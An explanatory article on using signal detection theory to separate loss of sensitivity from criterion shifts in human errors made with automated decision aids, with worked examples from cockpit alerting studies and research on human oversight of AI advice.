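# Signal detection theory for decomposing errors made with automated decision aids

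## Aided errors as signal detection outcomes

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence. It grew out of engineering work in the 1950s on signals in noisy communication channels, and psychologists soon adopted it for experiments on hearing and sight. Analysts now apply it to tasks such as baggage screening, medical diagnosis and industrial inspection, in which someone has to decide whether a thing of interest (the signal) is present or there is only the ordinary background (the noise). The theory splits performance into two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the person tells signal from noise, and the criterion is how much evidence the person requires before saying yes.

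A decision aid is an automated system that alerts an operator when it classifies a signal as present and otherwise stays silent. People who work with an aid sometimes miss a signal that it missed or act on its false alarm, which psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of this bias with older automation, in aviation and monitoring tasks, and with AI tools, including tools for medical diagnosis. The size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

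Errors made with an automated aid have two possible causes. The operator might look less carefully at the raw data, and so be worse at telling signal from noise. Or the operator might look just as carefully but require more or less evidence after getting the aid's advice. The errors look the same to an observer, but a remedy for one cause may not fix the other.

### Eight outcomes of an aided decision

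A traffic alert in a cockpit is a typical aid. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had twelve student pilots hold a cursor on target with a joystick while a small display showed other aircraft. The pilots also had to pick out every aircraft that would come within three nautical miles of their own. An alert helped them by turning the border of the display red or playing a voice that said "conflict conflict". The researchers deliberately made the alert imperfect. Of the 80 aircraft in a condition, 46 were real conflicts and 34 were not. The alert went off for 36 of the conflicts and missed the other 10. It also went off for 10 of the harmless aircraft and stayed silent for the other 24.

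Those four counts are the four outcomes of any yes-or-no detector. An alarm is a hit if the conflict is real and a false alarm if the aircraft is harmless. Silence is a miss if the conflict is real and a correct rejection if the aircraft is harmless. The hit rate is the share of signals to which the detector answers yes (36 of 46, or 78%), and the false alarm rate is the share of noise cases to which it answers yes (10 of 34, or 29%). Subtracting these rates from 100% gives the miss rate and the correct rejection rate, respectively. Aid accuracy, the share of all cases that the aid judges correctly, is 60 of 80, or 75%.

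The pilot's later answer about the same aircraft is also a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct rejection. Combining the true state, the aid's output and the pilot's answer gives eight possible outcomes.

| True state | Aid | Operator | Operator's outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Alarm | Yes | Hit | Both right |
| Signal | Alarm | No | Miss | Error although the aid was right |
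| Signal | Silence | Yes | Hit | Operator catches the aid's miss |
| Signal | Silence | No | Miss | **Omission error** |
| Noise | Alarm | Yes | False alarm | **Commission error** |
| Noise | Alarm | No | Correct rejection | Operator overrules a false alarm |
| Noise | Silence | Yes | False alarm | Error although the aid was right |
| Noise | Silence | No | Correct rejection | Both right |

An omission error is therefore narrower than a miss. A pilot who disregards a correct alert has missed a conflict but has not made an omission error, because the aid detected the conflict. Similarly, a commission error is a false alarm that follows a false alarm from the aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes pilots in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco who got a false engine-fire message and could check five other indicators of fire.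 Nearly all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### The same events with and without an aid

A high count of omission errors does not by itself show that the aid caused them, since people also miss things without one. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick designed an experiment to test whether the aid was responsible. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. A joystick tracking task took up most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge went into its red zone, and a reset button when three gauges did so together. There were 100 such events in all.

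Half the students had only the map and gauges. The other half also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the instruments were always accurate but that the aid was not. The aid did not announce six events, and on six others it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted.

The aided students missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while the unaided students missed 0.18 (3%) of the same six. The discussion in Skitka's report lists the aided group as 65% correct on these events, which does not fit the mean of 2.44. Aviation Today's account of the published article also gives the miss rate as 41%. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong directives. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

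Students with the aid still performed better overall. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, the aided group responded correctly to 83.0 and the unaided group to 71.9. Over all 100 events, the aided group had 88.7 correct responses and the unaided group 83.7. That gap probably understates the aid's benefit, because the unaided total adds up only if all six wrong-directive events count as correct for students who never received a directive.

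The events were identical, so the comparison of 41% with 3% is strong evidence that the aid's presence changed something. Skitka concludes that the aided students were less vigilant, which may be right. But students who watched the gauges as closely as ever would also have missed more of these events if they took the aid's silence as a reason to doubt readings near the edge of the red zone. Separating the two explanations requires a model of how people turn evidence into an answer.

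### Evidence, sensitivity and criterion

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* starts with an observer on a foggy street who hears a sound like footsteps, sees a faint outline ahead, and must decide whether someone is coming. The theory assumes that the observer combines all such cues into a single number, the strength of the evidence. This number tends to be higher when someone is there, but it varies between occasions even when the true state is the same, because both the fog and the observer's nervous system vary. The observer says yes when the number exceeds a fixed value, called the criterion.

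In the standard version, the evidence follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution for both noise and signal cases, with the same standard deviation but a higher mean for signals. The two curves overlap, so the same amount of evidence can come from either a noise case or a signal case, and some errors are unavoidable.

Signal detection theory applies even when the evidence is clearly visible. In *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, O'Brien and Feldman apply it to gauges that are easy to read. The readings in their experiment averaged 3 when the system was normal and 4 when it was failing, with a standard deviation of 1.54 in both states. A person could therefore read a value of 3.5 correctly and still not know whether the system was failing.

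Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the means of the two curves in standard deviations. One of those gauges has a d' of 1/1.54, about 0.65, and an observer who makes the best use of four independent ones could reach twice that, about 1.30. The evidence inside a person's head is not open to inspection in this way, but the hit rate and false alarm rate reveal where the curves lie:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

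c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The criterion c is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two means, again in standard deviations. At c = 0 the operator favours neither answer. A negative c means readier to say yes, and a positive c means stricter. The formulas also run in the other direction. With Φ for the share of a standard normal curve below a given point,

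hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

An operator with d' = 2 and c = 0 works without an aid in a task where signal and noise are equally common and misses and false alarms are equally serious. The criterion lies one standard deviation from each mean. The hit rate is Φ(1), or 84.1%, so the operator misses 15.9% of signals. The false alarm rate is Φ(−1), which is also 15.9%, so the overall error rate is 15.9%.

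The same arithmetic applies to a machine. In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) list as one of the theory's advantages that it puts human, machine and joint performance on one scale. An unbiased aid with d' = 3 has its criterion 1.5 standard deviations from each mean, which gives a hit rate of 93.3% and false alarm and error rates of 6.7% each.

Over 1,000 cases, the aid is wrong on about 67, and omission and commission errors can occur only on those 67. An operator who copies the aid makes all 67 errors and no others. An operator who ignores the aid, and whose errors are independent of the aid's, makes about 11 omission and commission errors, plus about 148 errors on cases where the aid was right. An analyst who counts only omission and commission errors would prefer the second operator, who makes more than twice as many errors in all.

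The equations assume that the two curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that yes-or-no answers alone cannot test this assumption, and that equal width is the more doubtful part. If the widths differ, d' will change as the criterion moves, even though the operator's ability to discriminate has not changed. This matters when an analyst wants to know whether an aid has altered d' or the criterion, and it affects how the analyst should collect data and estimate both quantities from counts.

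### One miss rate, two causes

Operators A and B both miss 30.9% of signals. Operator A has d' = 1 and an unbiased criterion. Operator B has d' = 2, like the unaided operator above, but a strict criterion of c = 0.5. Operator C has the same sensitivity as B but a criterion of c = −0.5, which is equally biased towards yes.

| | d' | c | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
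| Unaided operator | 2 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Aid alone | 3 | 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Operator A | 1 | 0 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Operator B | 2 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Operator C | 2 | −0.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 18.8% |

The false alarm rates of A and B distinguish them, but their miss rates do not. A needs better evidence, perhaps from training or a clearer display. B already has the evidence but does not act on it. B would miss fewer signals just by saying yes more often, but would also make more false alarms.

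Total error also fails to distinguish B from C, since they are wrong equally often but in opposite directions. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this criticism of research on AI decision support, where evaluations tend to measure accuracy and how often users agree with the AI. Neither measure shows whether the system's design has shifted the user's evidence threshold.

An older example comes from factories, where quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias, not a decline in sensitivity from failing eyesight or attention. They add that the remedies for a change in bias would not work if declining sensitivity were the cause.

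The formulas can be used to quantify the ambiguity in Skitka's experiment. If we treat the group averages as one typical student's rates, a miss rate of 3% places the criterion 1.88 standard deviations below the mean of the signal curve, and a miss rate of 41% places it 0.24 below. The distance between the criterion and the signal mean therefore shrank by about 1.6 standard deviations. The signal curve may have moved down towards the noise, as it would if students stopped looking at the gauges. The criterion may instead have moved up, or both may have moved. To tell which happened, we would need to know how often students pressed a button when the aid was silent and nothing had happened, which Skitka does not report.

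A later study in the same report has a similar difficulty. It tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Students warned about both kinds of error made 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. Omission errors did not change. The warning could have made students check the instruments more often or only made them warier of the aid's directives, and either change would reduce commission errors.

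### Predictive value and human error probability

Hit and false alarm rates start from the true state and give the chance of an alarm. The operator needs the reverse, because the operator has heard the alarm and does not know the true state. The predictive value of an alarm is the share of alarms that are correct, and the predictive value of silence is the share of silences that are correct. If p is the base rate, meaning the share of cases that contain a signal, then

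predictive value of an alarm = (p × hit rate) / [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate]

In the traffic experiment, 36 of the 46 alarms (78%) and 24 of the 34 silences (71%) were correct. Wickens and Colcombe then ran a second experiment with a lower alarm threshold. The alert caught 42 of the 46 conflicts but also went off for 16 harmless aircraft. The share of alarms that were correct fell to 72% and the share of silences that were correct rose to 82%, although the alert's sensitivity hardly changed.

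The base rate can affect predictive value far more than the threshold does. When signal and noise are equally common, the aid with d' = 3 is correct 93.3% of the time, whether it sounds an alarm or stays silent. If only one case in a hundred contains a signal, the same aid with the same threshold is correct in just 12% of its alarms but more than 99.9% of the time when it stays silent. Signals are normally rare in the field, and Wickens and Colcombe cite air traffic control systems in which well over half of the alarms may be false. An operator there has good reason to doubt most alarms. How far the operator's criterion should move after an alarm or silence depends on these predictive values.

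Risk analysts combine human error probabilities (HEPs) with equipment failure rates to estimate how often an accident will occur. An HEP is the chance that a person fails a defined task under defined conditions. When the person uses a decision aid, the task definition has to include what the aid did. Skitka's aided students had an HEP of about 0.41 for responding to an event that the aid had not announced, but they made only 2.4 omission errors per 100 events overall because the aid seldom failed to announce one. Using 0.41 as the chance of missing any event would overstate that chance by a factor of about 17, and using 0.024 for unannounced events would understate it by the same factor.

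### Operator and alarm as two detectors in series

Wickens and Colcombe trace research on the joint performance of human and alarm to Pollack and Madans in 1964, and credit the detailed analysis to Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*. Sorkin and Woods considered automated factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automated subsystem monitors the process. The human is what they call an alerted monitor, who examines the data after an alarm and confirms or overrules it. A signal must then pass two detectors in sequence, each with a sensitivity and a criterion. Sorkin and Woods treated the two as observers of partly correlated noisy channels, so what misled the alarm might also mislead the person.

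Their main result is that the best alarm threshold for the alarm alone is not the best for the alarm and operator as a pair. The running example can reproduce this in simplified form, with independent errors. If the operator, with d' = 2 and c = 0, looks at the data only after an alarm, the pair detects a signal only when the aid raises an alarm and the operator also judges that a signal is present. This happens on 0.933 × 0.841, or 78.5%, of signal trials. The pair's false alarm rate is only 1.1%, but its overall error rate is 11.3%, worse than the aid alone. Lowering the aid's criterion to −0.5 raises the aid's own error rate from 6.7% to 9.1% but reduces the pair's to 10.1%, because more signals reach the operator, who rejects most of the extra false alarms.

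This calculation assumes that the operator checks every alarm with the same care, however many there are, so it doesn't show that alarms should always be set to go off more readily. A pilot who is busy flying may check less carefully when alarms are frequent. Wickens and Colcombe interpret Sorkin and Woods as showing that the operator and alarm together can outperform the operator alone only when the alarm's false alarm rate is fairly low. The operator's sensitivity and criterion may both depend on the aid, so an analyst has to measure them with the aid switched on.

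## Collecting the data and estimating sensitivity and criterion

To find out how an aid has affected an operator, an analyst needs the operator's hit and false alarm rates after alarms, after silence and without the aid. Calculating d' and c from those rates takes a few lines of arithmetic. Getting reliable rates is harder because the most informative cases are those the aid gets wrong, and an accurate aid produces few of them.

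### Designing the data collection

The unaided baseline should come from the same people as the aided data, judging cases of the same difficulty, with the same share of signals. Skitka compared two separate groups of students, so the results could not show how any one student changed. If everyone works both with and without the aid, half should start with it and half without, so that practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets in which people judged items such as skin lesions, deepfake videos and hotel reviews. In five of them, the same people had judged the same cases with and without AI advice.

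Matching the cases overall is not enough if the aid tends to fail on cases that people also find hard. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. They simulated a procedure in which a second person, who had not seen the AI's advice, settled disagreements between the AI and a first person. The second person was right in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but in only 47% of those where it was wrong. In such cases, an operator will appear less sensitive when the aid is wrong, even if using the aid has not changed their sensitivity. Researchers can correct for this by running the aid on the unaided cases too, hiding its output from the operator, and calculating one baseline for the cases where it would have sounded an alarm and another for those where it would not.

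The aid can give its advice before the operator judges the case or after the operator has given a first answer. A first answer provides a baseline for every case, so the analyst can see exactly which answers the advice changed. But people may stand by their first answer. In Berger and colleagues' data, people who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time. A more basic problem is that an operator who has already examined a case cannot react to the aid by examining it less carefully, so this design cannot detect one of the two causes that the analysis is meant to separate. For an alarm that operators normally hear first, it is better to give the advice first and collect the baseline in separate unaided sessions.

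Records from real operations rarely have such a clear order. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, examined air traffic controllers who acted independently of an alert or waited for more information after one. A log therefore has to record when both the alert and the action occurred, since an action that came before the alert was not a response to it.

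The analyst also has to know the true state of every case, including those on which the operator and the aid agreed. Experimenters know it because they created the cases. In a hospital or control room, people often investigate only the cases that someone has flagged, so omission errors, in which the operator misses a signal that the aid also missed, may never enter the records. For some judgments, the truth also depends on a standard that someone has to choose. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) makes this point about people who check AI outputs for unfairness.

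Finally, the aid has to be wrong often enough to estimate the operator's sensitivity and criterion. An experimenter can add aid errors, but this makes the aid less accurate and gives the operator good reason to rely on it less. Keeping the accuracy realistic means running more trials or recruiting more people, which costs money. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum contrast resource-intensive testing of this kind with checklists, which are simple but may not be effective.

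### Estimates from one table of counts

Suppose the operator with an unaided d' of 2 and no bias judges 2,000 cases using the aid with a d' of 3. Half the cases contain a signal.

| True state | Aid | Cases | Operator says yes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Alarm | 933 | 884 | 94.7% |
| Signal | Silence | 67 | 43 | 64.2% |
| Noise | Alarm | 67 | 24 | 35.8% |
| Noise | Silence | 933 | 49 | 5.3% |

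The operator's within-output sensitivity is d' calculated separately for each output of the aid. After an alarm, the hit rate is 884/933, which has a z of 1.62, and the false alarm rate is 24/67, which has a z of −0.36. So

d' after an alarm = 1.62 − (−0.36) = 1.98

c after an alarm = −½ (1.62 − 0.36) = −0.63

After silence, the two z values are 0.36 and −1.62, which again give d' = 1.98, but c = +0.63. The operator tells signal from noise equally well after an alarm and after silence, and about as well as without the aid. However, the operator requires much less evidence to report a signal after an alarm than after silence, with the two criteria 1.26 standard deviations apart.

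The contingent criterion model predicts this pattern. In that model, the operator keeps the same sensitivity but uses one criterion after an alarm and another after silence. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) trace the model to Robinson and Sorkin in 1985 in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*. They warn that any strategy of tending to agree with the aid will also produce a gap between the two criteria.

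Pooled sensitivity is calculated from the operator's final answers, without separating them by the aid's output. The operator said yes to 927 of the 1,000 signals and 73 of the 1,000 noise cases, which gives d' = 2.91 and c = 0. This sensitivity is higher than either within-output figure because the final answers also contain the aid's information. An analyst who compared 2.91 with the unaided 2 might conclude that the operator had become better at reading the evidence, when the operator had only moved the criterion in response to the aid. Pooled sensitivity is still the right measure of how well the operator and aid perform together. In this example the operator makes 146 errors, or 7.3%, which is less than half the unaided rate but slightly more than the aid makes alone. Only 48 of the 146 are omission or commission errors.

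### Treating the aid's error as the signal

An analyst can also use the same data to measure how well the operator notices the aid's errors. In this second coding, the "signal" is an error by the aid and a "yes" is a decision to override the aid. The aid was wrong on 134 cases, and the operator overrode it on 86 of them, correcting 43 misses and 43 false alarms. The aid was right on 1,866 cases, and the operator wrongly overrode it on 98 of them.

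| Aid's judgment | Cases | Operator overrides | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 134 | 86 | 64.2% |
| Right | 1,866 | 98 | 5.3% |

These rates give d' = 1.98 and c = +0.63. The positive criterion now means the operator requires a good deal of evidence before overriding the aid.

Researchers who study human oversight of AI tend to use this coding. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors in a system's outputs, and they apply sensitivity and response bias to that task. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat error detection as one form of effective oversight. It is more demanding than taking over when the AI fails, but less demanding than working with the AI to get better results than either could alone. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) applied signal detection theory to two online experiments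 in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. Both the information people got beforehand and the way information was presented during the task affected how well they detected errors.

Other studies use the same cells under different names. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice about market listings, calls overriding a wrong AI "corrective override" and overriding a correct one "detrimental override". The operator in the table has rates of 64.2% and 5.3%, respectively. Berger and colleagues reverse the labels, so that following correct advice is a hit and following wrong advice is a false alarm. This leaves d' unchanged and changes only the sign of c.

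Berger and colleagues' figures are still not comparable with those in the table, because their model assumes that people never change an answer the AI agrees with, and so covers only cases where the person and the AI disagree. If the operator in the table had first answered alone and then moved the criterion by 0.63 on the same evidence, d' would be about 1.2 in those cases. It is lower there because the operator's evidence favoured a different answer from the aid's in every case, so differences in that evidence are less useful for distinguishing when the aid is right from when it is wrong.

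Within a single output, the two codings always give the same d'. After silence, overriding the aid means saying yes, so the calculations are identical. After an alarm, it means saying no, which only reverses the sign of c. The codings can give different values when the analyst pools alarms and silences, as is usual with the second coding. They are sure to agree if sensitivity is the same after both outputs and the two criteria are equally far from zero in opposite directions, as they are here. But if the operator ignores silence (c = 0) and moves the criterion to −1.26 after an alarm, within-output d' is still 2, while the second coding gives 1.67 and falsely suggests a loss of sensitivity.

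Rare signals can make the distortion extreme. If one case in a hundred contains a signal, 99% of this aid's errors are false alarms and 99% of its correct judgments are silences. An operator who always says no, without looking at the evidence, overrides 99% of the aid's errors and only 1% of its correct judgments. The second coding gives this operator a d' of 4.65, even though their responses don't distinguish signal from noise. Calculating d' separately for alarms and silences avoids this problem.

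### Correcting rates of 0 or 1

A hit or false alarm rate of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite z, so d' is undefined. This is common when the aid makes few errors, because an operator who sees only three false alarms may well give the same answer to all of them. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared two remedies. The 1/(2N) rule replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate, and leaves all other rates alone. The log-linear rule adds half a response to each cell:

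corrected rate = (number of yes answers + 0.5) / (N + 1)

In Hautus's simulations, the log-linear rule was usually less biased than the 1/(2N) rule and always erred by underestimating d', while the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. With a true d' of 1, a very lax criterion and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule's estimates averaged 0.56.

People who recommend the log-linear rule apply it to all the data, whether or not a rate is extreme, so that every participant gets the same treatment. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, instead used the rule only when a rate equalled 0 or 1.

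The choice of correction matters a great deal in small samples. For an operator who says yes to 44 of 47 correct alarms and to none of three false alarms, the 1/(2N) rule gives a d' of 2.5 and the log-linear rule gives 2.6. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, also tried replacing a count of zero with 0.0001, which would give this operator a d' of 5.5. Miller found that dropping the undefined cases also biases the average d'.

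### How little 100 trials reveal

The precision of d' depends separately on the numbers of signal and noise trials. Miller gives a standard approximation, due to Gourevitch and Galanter:

variance of d' ≈ H(1 − H) / [N(signal) × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N(noise) × φ(z(F))²]

Here H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at the given point. The standard error of d' is the square root of this variance, and the standard error of c is half as large.

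For the 1,000 alarms in the main example, the first term is 0.005 and the second is 0.025. The standard error of d' is therefore 0.17, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.65 to 2.32. The 67 false alarms account for 84% of the variance, so 1,000 more correct alarms would hardly narrow the interval.

If the operator completes only 100 aided trials, a 93% accurate aid will be wrong on about seven, with three or four false alarms and as many misses. The standard error of d' after an alarm rises to about 0.76, and the interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 3.5. These figures assume that the formula works with so few trials, but Miller found it quite accurate only with at least 50 to 100 trials per condition.

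The next table lists every possible outcome when the operator receives exactly three false alarms and says yes to 44 of 47 correct alarms. The estimates use the log-linear rule. The operator's true values are d' = 2 and c = −0.63 in every row.

| Yes answers to three false alarms | Chance | Estimated d' | Estimated c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 2.60 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 44% | 1.77 | −0.57 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.14 | −0.89 |
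| 3 | 5% | 0.30 | −1.30 |

A single answer changes the estimate of d' by at least 0.6. The estimates of d' and the criterion also change together, so an operator who happens to accept two of the three false alarms appears both to have lost sensitivity and to have moved the criterion too far. Combining alarms and silences in the second coding reduces the standard error of d' to about 0.54, but it requires assuming that the operator behaves symmetrically after the two outputs.

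Comparing conditions with different numbers of trials is also risky because the bias in d' depends on sample size. Miller simulated experiments in which every participant had a true d' of 2.56, but half had 20 signal and 20 noise trials while the other half had 80 of each. A standard test found significantly higher sensitivity in the group with fewer trials in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. The same problem can arise when an analyst compares an unaided baseline of 50 signal and 50 noise cases with alarms on 47 signal and three noise cases.

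### Combining participants

Combining counts from many participants provides more aid errors to analyze, but it can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose that everyone has d' = 2, half the group ignores the aid, and the other half moves the criterion to −1.26 after an alarm. The combined counts after an alarm give d' = 1.67. If everyone used the same criterion without the aid, the unaided baseline would show no such drop, so differences in how far people trust the aid would look like worse discrimination.

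Calculating d' for each person and then averaging avoids this mixing but brings back the problem of tiny samples. A hierarchical Bayesian model is a compromise. It treats each person's number of yes answers as a random draw, with the chance of a yes set by that person's d' and c. It also treats each person's d' and c as draws from a group distribution, and estimates its mean and spread from everyone's data. The analyst supplies a prior distribution for the group values, and the software combines it with the counts to produce a range of plausible values for each person and for the group. A count of zero out of three needs no correction because the model uses the counts directly.

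Statistical packages can fit the same model as a probit regression with effects that vary between people:

chance of a yes = Φ(d' × x − c), where x is +½ for a signal and −½ for noise

The analyst lets both d' and c depend on whether the person had an alarm, silence or no aid.

The model pulls uncertain individual estimates towards the group average. If people's true sensitivities have a standard deviation of 0.5, someone whose 100 aided trials suggest a d' of 1 after an alarm, in a group that averages 2, will get an estimate of about 1.7, which mostly reflects the group. The group average is much more precise. Thirty people with 100 trials each would give it a standard error of about 0.17, as good as one person with 2,000 trials. With so few aid errors per person, the assumed shape of the group distribution and the prior can affect the results, so the analyst should repeat the analysis with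 other reasonable choices.

### Unequal variances and confidence ratings

So far the evidence has had the same spread on signal and noise trials. In many detection tasks it does not. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, analysed 11 datasets in which people reported whether a visual target was present. On average, the signal curve was about one and a half times as wide as the noise curve. They compared d' with a measure that allows for the difference:

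d_a = μ / √[(1 + σ²)/2]

Here μ is the distance between the two means and σ is the standard deviation of the signal curve, both in units of the noise curve's standard deviation. When the curves are equally wide, d_a equals d'. Across the datasets, d' averaged 1.85, which was 29% higher than the d_a of 1.43 that the researchers estimated from confidence ratings. The overestimate tended to be larger for people with stricter criteria.

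That last finding is a serious problem for research on aids, because a good aid makes the criterion lax after an alarm and strict after silence. For example, an operator with d_a = 2, a signal curve 1.5 times as wide as the noise curve, and the same false alarm rates as in the main example will have a d' of 1.82 after an alarm and 2.24 after silence. An analyst might conclude that the operator pays less attention after alarms, although the evidence is equally good in both cases. When the signal curve is wider, sensitivity may also be lower after silence even though d' is the same after both outputs.

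The analyst can use confidence ratings to compare the widths of the two curves. The operator answers on a scale such as "sure no", "probably no", "probably yes" and "sure yes". The analyst first counts only "sure yes" as a yes, which gives the hit and false alarm rates for a strict criterion. Counting "probably yes" as well gives the rates for a more lenient one, and so on down the scale. Plotting each hit rate against its false alarm rate produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the analyst plots the z values instead, normal distributions give a straight line with a slope of 1/σ, so a slope of 1 means equal widths.

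Separate curves for alarms, silence and unaided work give the analyst more than a single point from each. If the aid changed only the criterion, all the points should fall at different places on one curve. If sensitivity fell after one output, that output's curve should lie lower. Hautus adds that ratings reduce the need for corrections, since an analyst can merge neighbouring categories until no rate is 0 or 1. But ratings cannot make up for a shortage of aid errors. The 67 false alarms in the main example average only about 11 per category when spread over six categories.

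Asking for confidence ratings may be impractical in a fast task. Miyoshi and colleagues obtained similar results by treating faster answers as more confident, and the two versions of d_a had an average correlation of 0.88. However, their participants had no aid. With an aid, a quick yes after an alarm could mean that the operator saw strong evidence or accepted the alarm without looking. The equal-width assumption is safer when people choose between two patterns, such as upward and downward motion, than when they decide whether something is there.

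### Uncertain ground truth

A few wrong labels can substantially lower estimates of sensitivity. Suppose that 5% of the true states in the main example are mislabelled at random. The estimate of unaided d' would fall from 2 to 1.74, but the estimate after an alarm would fall further, from 1.98 to 1.33. Because correct alarms greatly outnumber false ones, mislabelling 5% of them would add about 47 real signals to the supposed false alarms, and these signals would make up 42% of that group. The operator would correctly say yes to nearly all of them, but the analyst would record those responses as commission errors. The aid would then appear to have made the operator less sensitive. The practical remedy is to check the labels of the aid's apparent errors first, along with a random sample of the rest to avoid correcting mistakes in only one direction.

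In other cases, no sharp line separates signal from noise. Parasuraman and colleagues illustrate this with air traffic control in their work on fuzzy signal detection theory. The rules for low-altitude cruise flight define a conflict as two aircraft coming within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. But a controller may treat two aircraft 8 miles apart as urgent when many others are climbing and descending, and not worry about two that pass 6 miles apart in level flight. Standard scoring would count acting in the first case as a false alarm.

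Fuzzy signal detection theory instead gives each event a value s between 0 and 1 for how far it is a signal, and each response a value r for how far it is a yes. The event then counts partly as one outcome and partly as another:

hit = the smaller of s and r

miss = s − r, or 0 if that is negative

false alarm = r − s, or 0 if that is negative

correct rejection = the smaller of 1 − s and 1 − r

A plain yes to an event with s = 0.8 is therefore 0.8 of a hit and 0.2 of a false alarm. The analyst adds up these fractions to get hit and false alarm rates, and calculates sensitivity and bias from them. This keeps information that a sharp cut-off would discard, but d' can depend on the function chosen to convert miles of separation into s. Also, if operators can answer only yes or no, either answer to an ambiguous event is partly an error. Fuzzy values of d' are therefore comparable only when they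 use the same function and the same kind of response. When most cases are clear, it is simpler to run the standard analysis twice, with a strict and a loose definition of the signal, and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Objections to the model

In *The A-B Signal Detection Theory Model*, Ernesto Bustamante (2007) rejects the normal curves, arguing that people in applied settings often use rules of thumb instead of comparing a continuous quantity with a cut-off. His a-b model replaces d' and c with a measure of accuracy, a, and a measure of response bias, b. His experiment casts doubt on the independence of detection and response, and in his simulations a and b captured the dependence between them more accurately.

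People may well use rules of thumb, but d' and c can still be useful summaries when they do, as with the readable gauges in O'Brien and Feldman's experiment. A dependence between detection and response also has other possible explanations, such as unequal variances. Measuring accuracy does not remove the need for a model. If accuracy means the average of the hit and correct rejection rates, an operator with d' = 2 scores 84% with an unbiased criterion but 74% at c = −1. If the normal model is right, this score would combine the effects of sensitivity and criterion, which the analyst wants to separate.

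J. D. Balakrishnan's objection is more troubling because it concerns whether criteria shift at all. If a criterion moves, a band of evidence that favours one answer should lead people to give the other, and their least confident answers should come from that band. In *Decision criteria do not shift*, Balakrishnan and MacDonald (2008) describe experiments in which one type of stimulus was nine times as common as the other and people strongly favoured the common answer. After allowing for how often each stimulus appeared, the least confident of these answers should have come mostly from the rare stimulus, but they came about equally often from both. The shape of the ROC curve also changed with the base rate, although under the theory only the position along the curve should change. Balakrishnan and MacDonald prefer models in which people accumulate evidence over time until they have enough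 to answer.

Defenders of the theory have offered several replies. Kornbrot's *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* reanalyzed some of Balakrishnan's data and found that people had voluntary control of their bias on every measure but one. Christoph Weidemann and Shane Mueller proposed that the criterion varies from trial to trial, and that the boundaries between confidence ratings vary even more, which would make a shift harder to detect. Balakrishnan and MacDonald answered that the same anomalies appear when response times replace ratings. *Decision noise may mask criterion shifts* (Weidemann & Mueller, 2008) then showed that noise in response times could also produce those anomalies, and concluded that the evidence was not enough to reject the idea that criteria shift.

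If the criterion varies from trial to trial, d' will underestimate how good the evidence is, and an aid that made the criterion less steady would appear to reduce sensitivity. An analyst can still use c to describe how an operator's yes rates change after an alarm or silence, and to predict errors in similar conditions. Claiming that the operator's internal cut-off has moved requires more support, and confidence ratings can test that claim. In the main example, a criterion of −0.63 after an alarm means that evidence at the cut-off is about 3.5 times as likely in a noise case as in a signal case. The operator's least confident yes answers to alarms should therefore be about 3.5 times as frequent among false alarms as among correct ones. A ratio near 1 would mean either that the criterion had not moved as the theory assumes or that the ratings were too noisy to tell.

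## Working out the best criterion after each output of the aid

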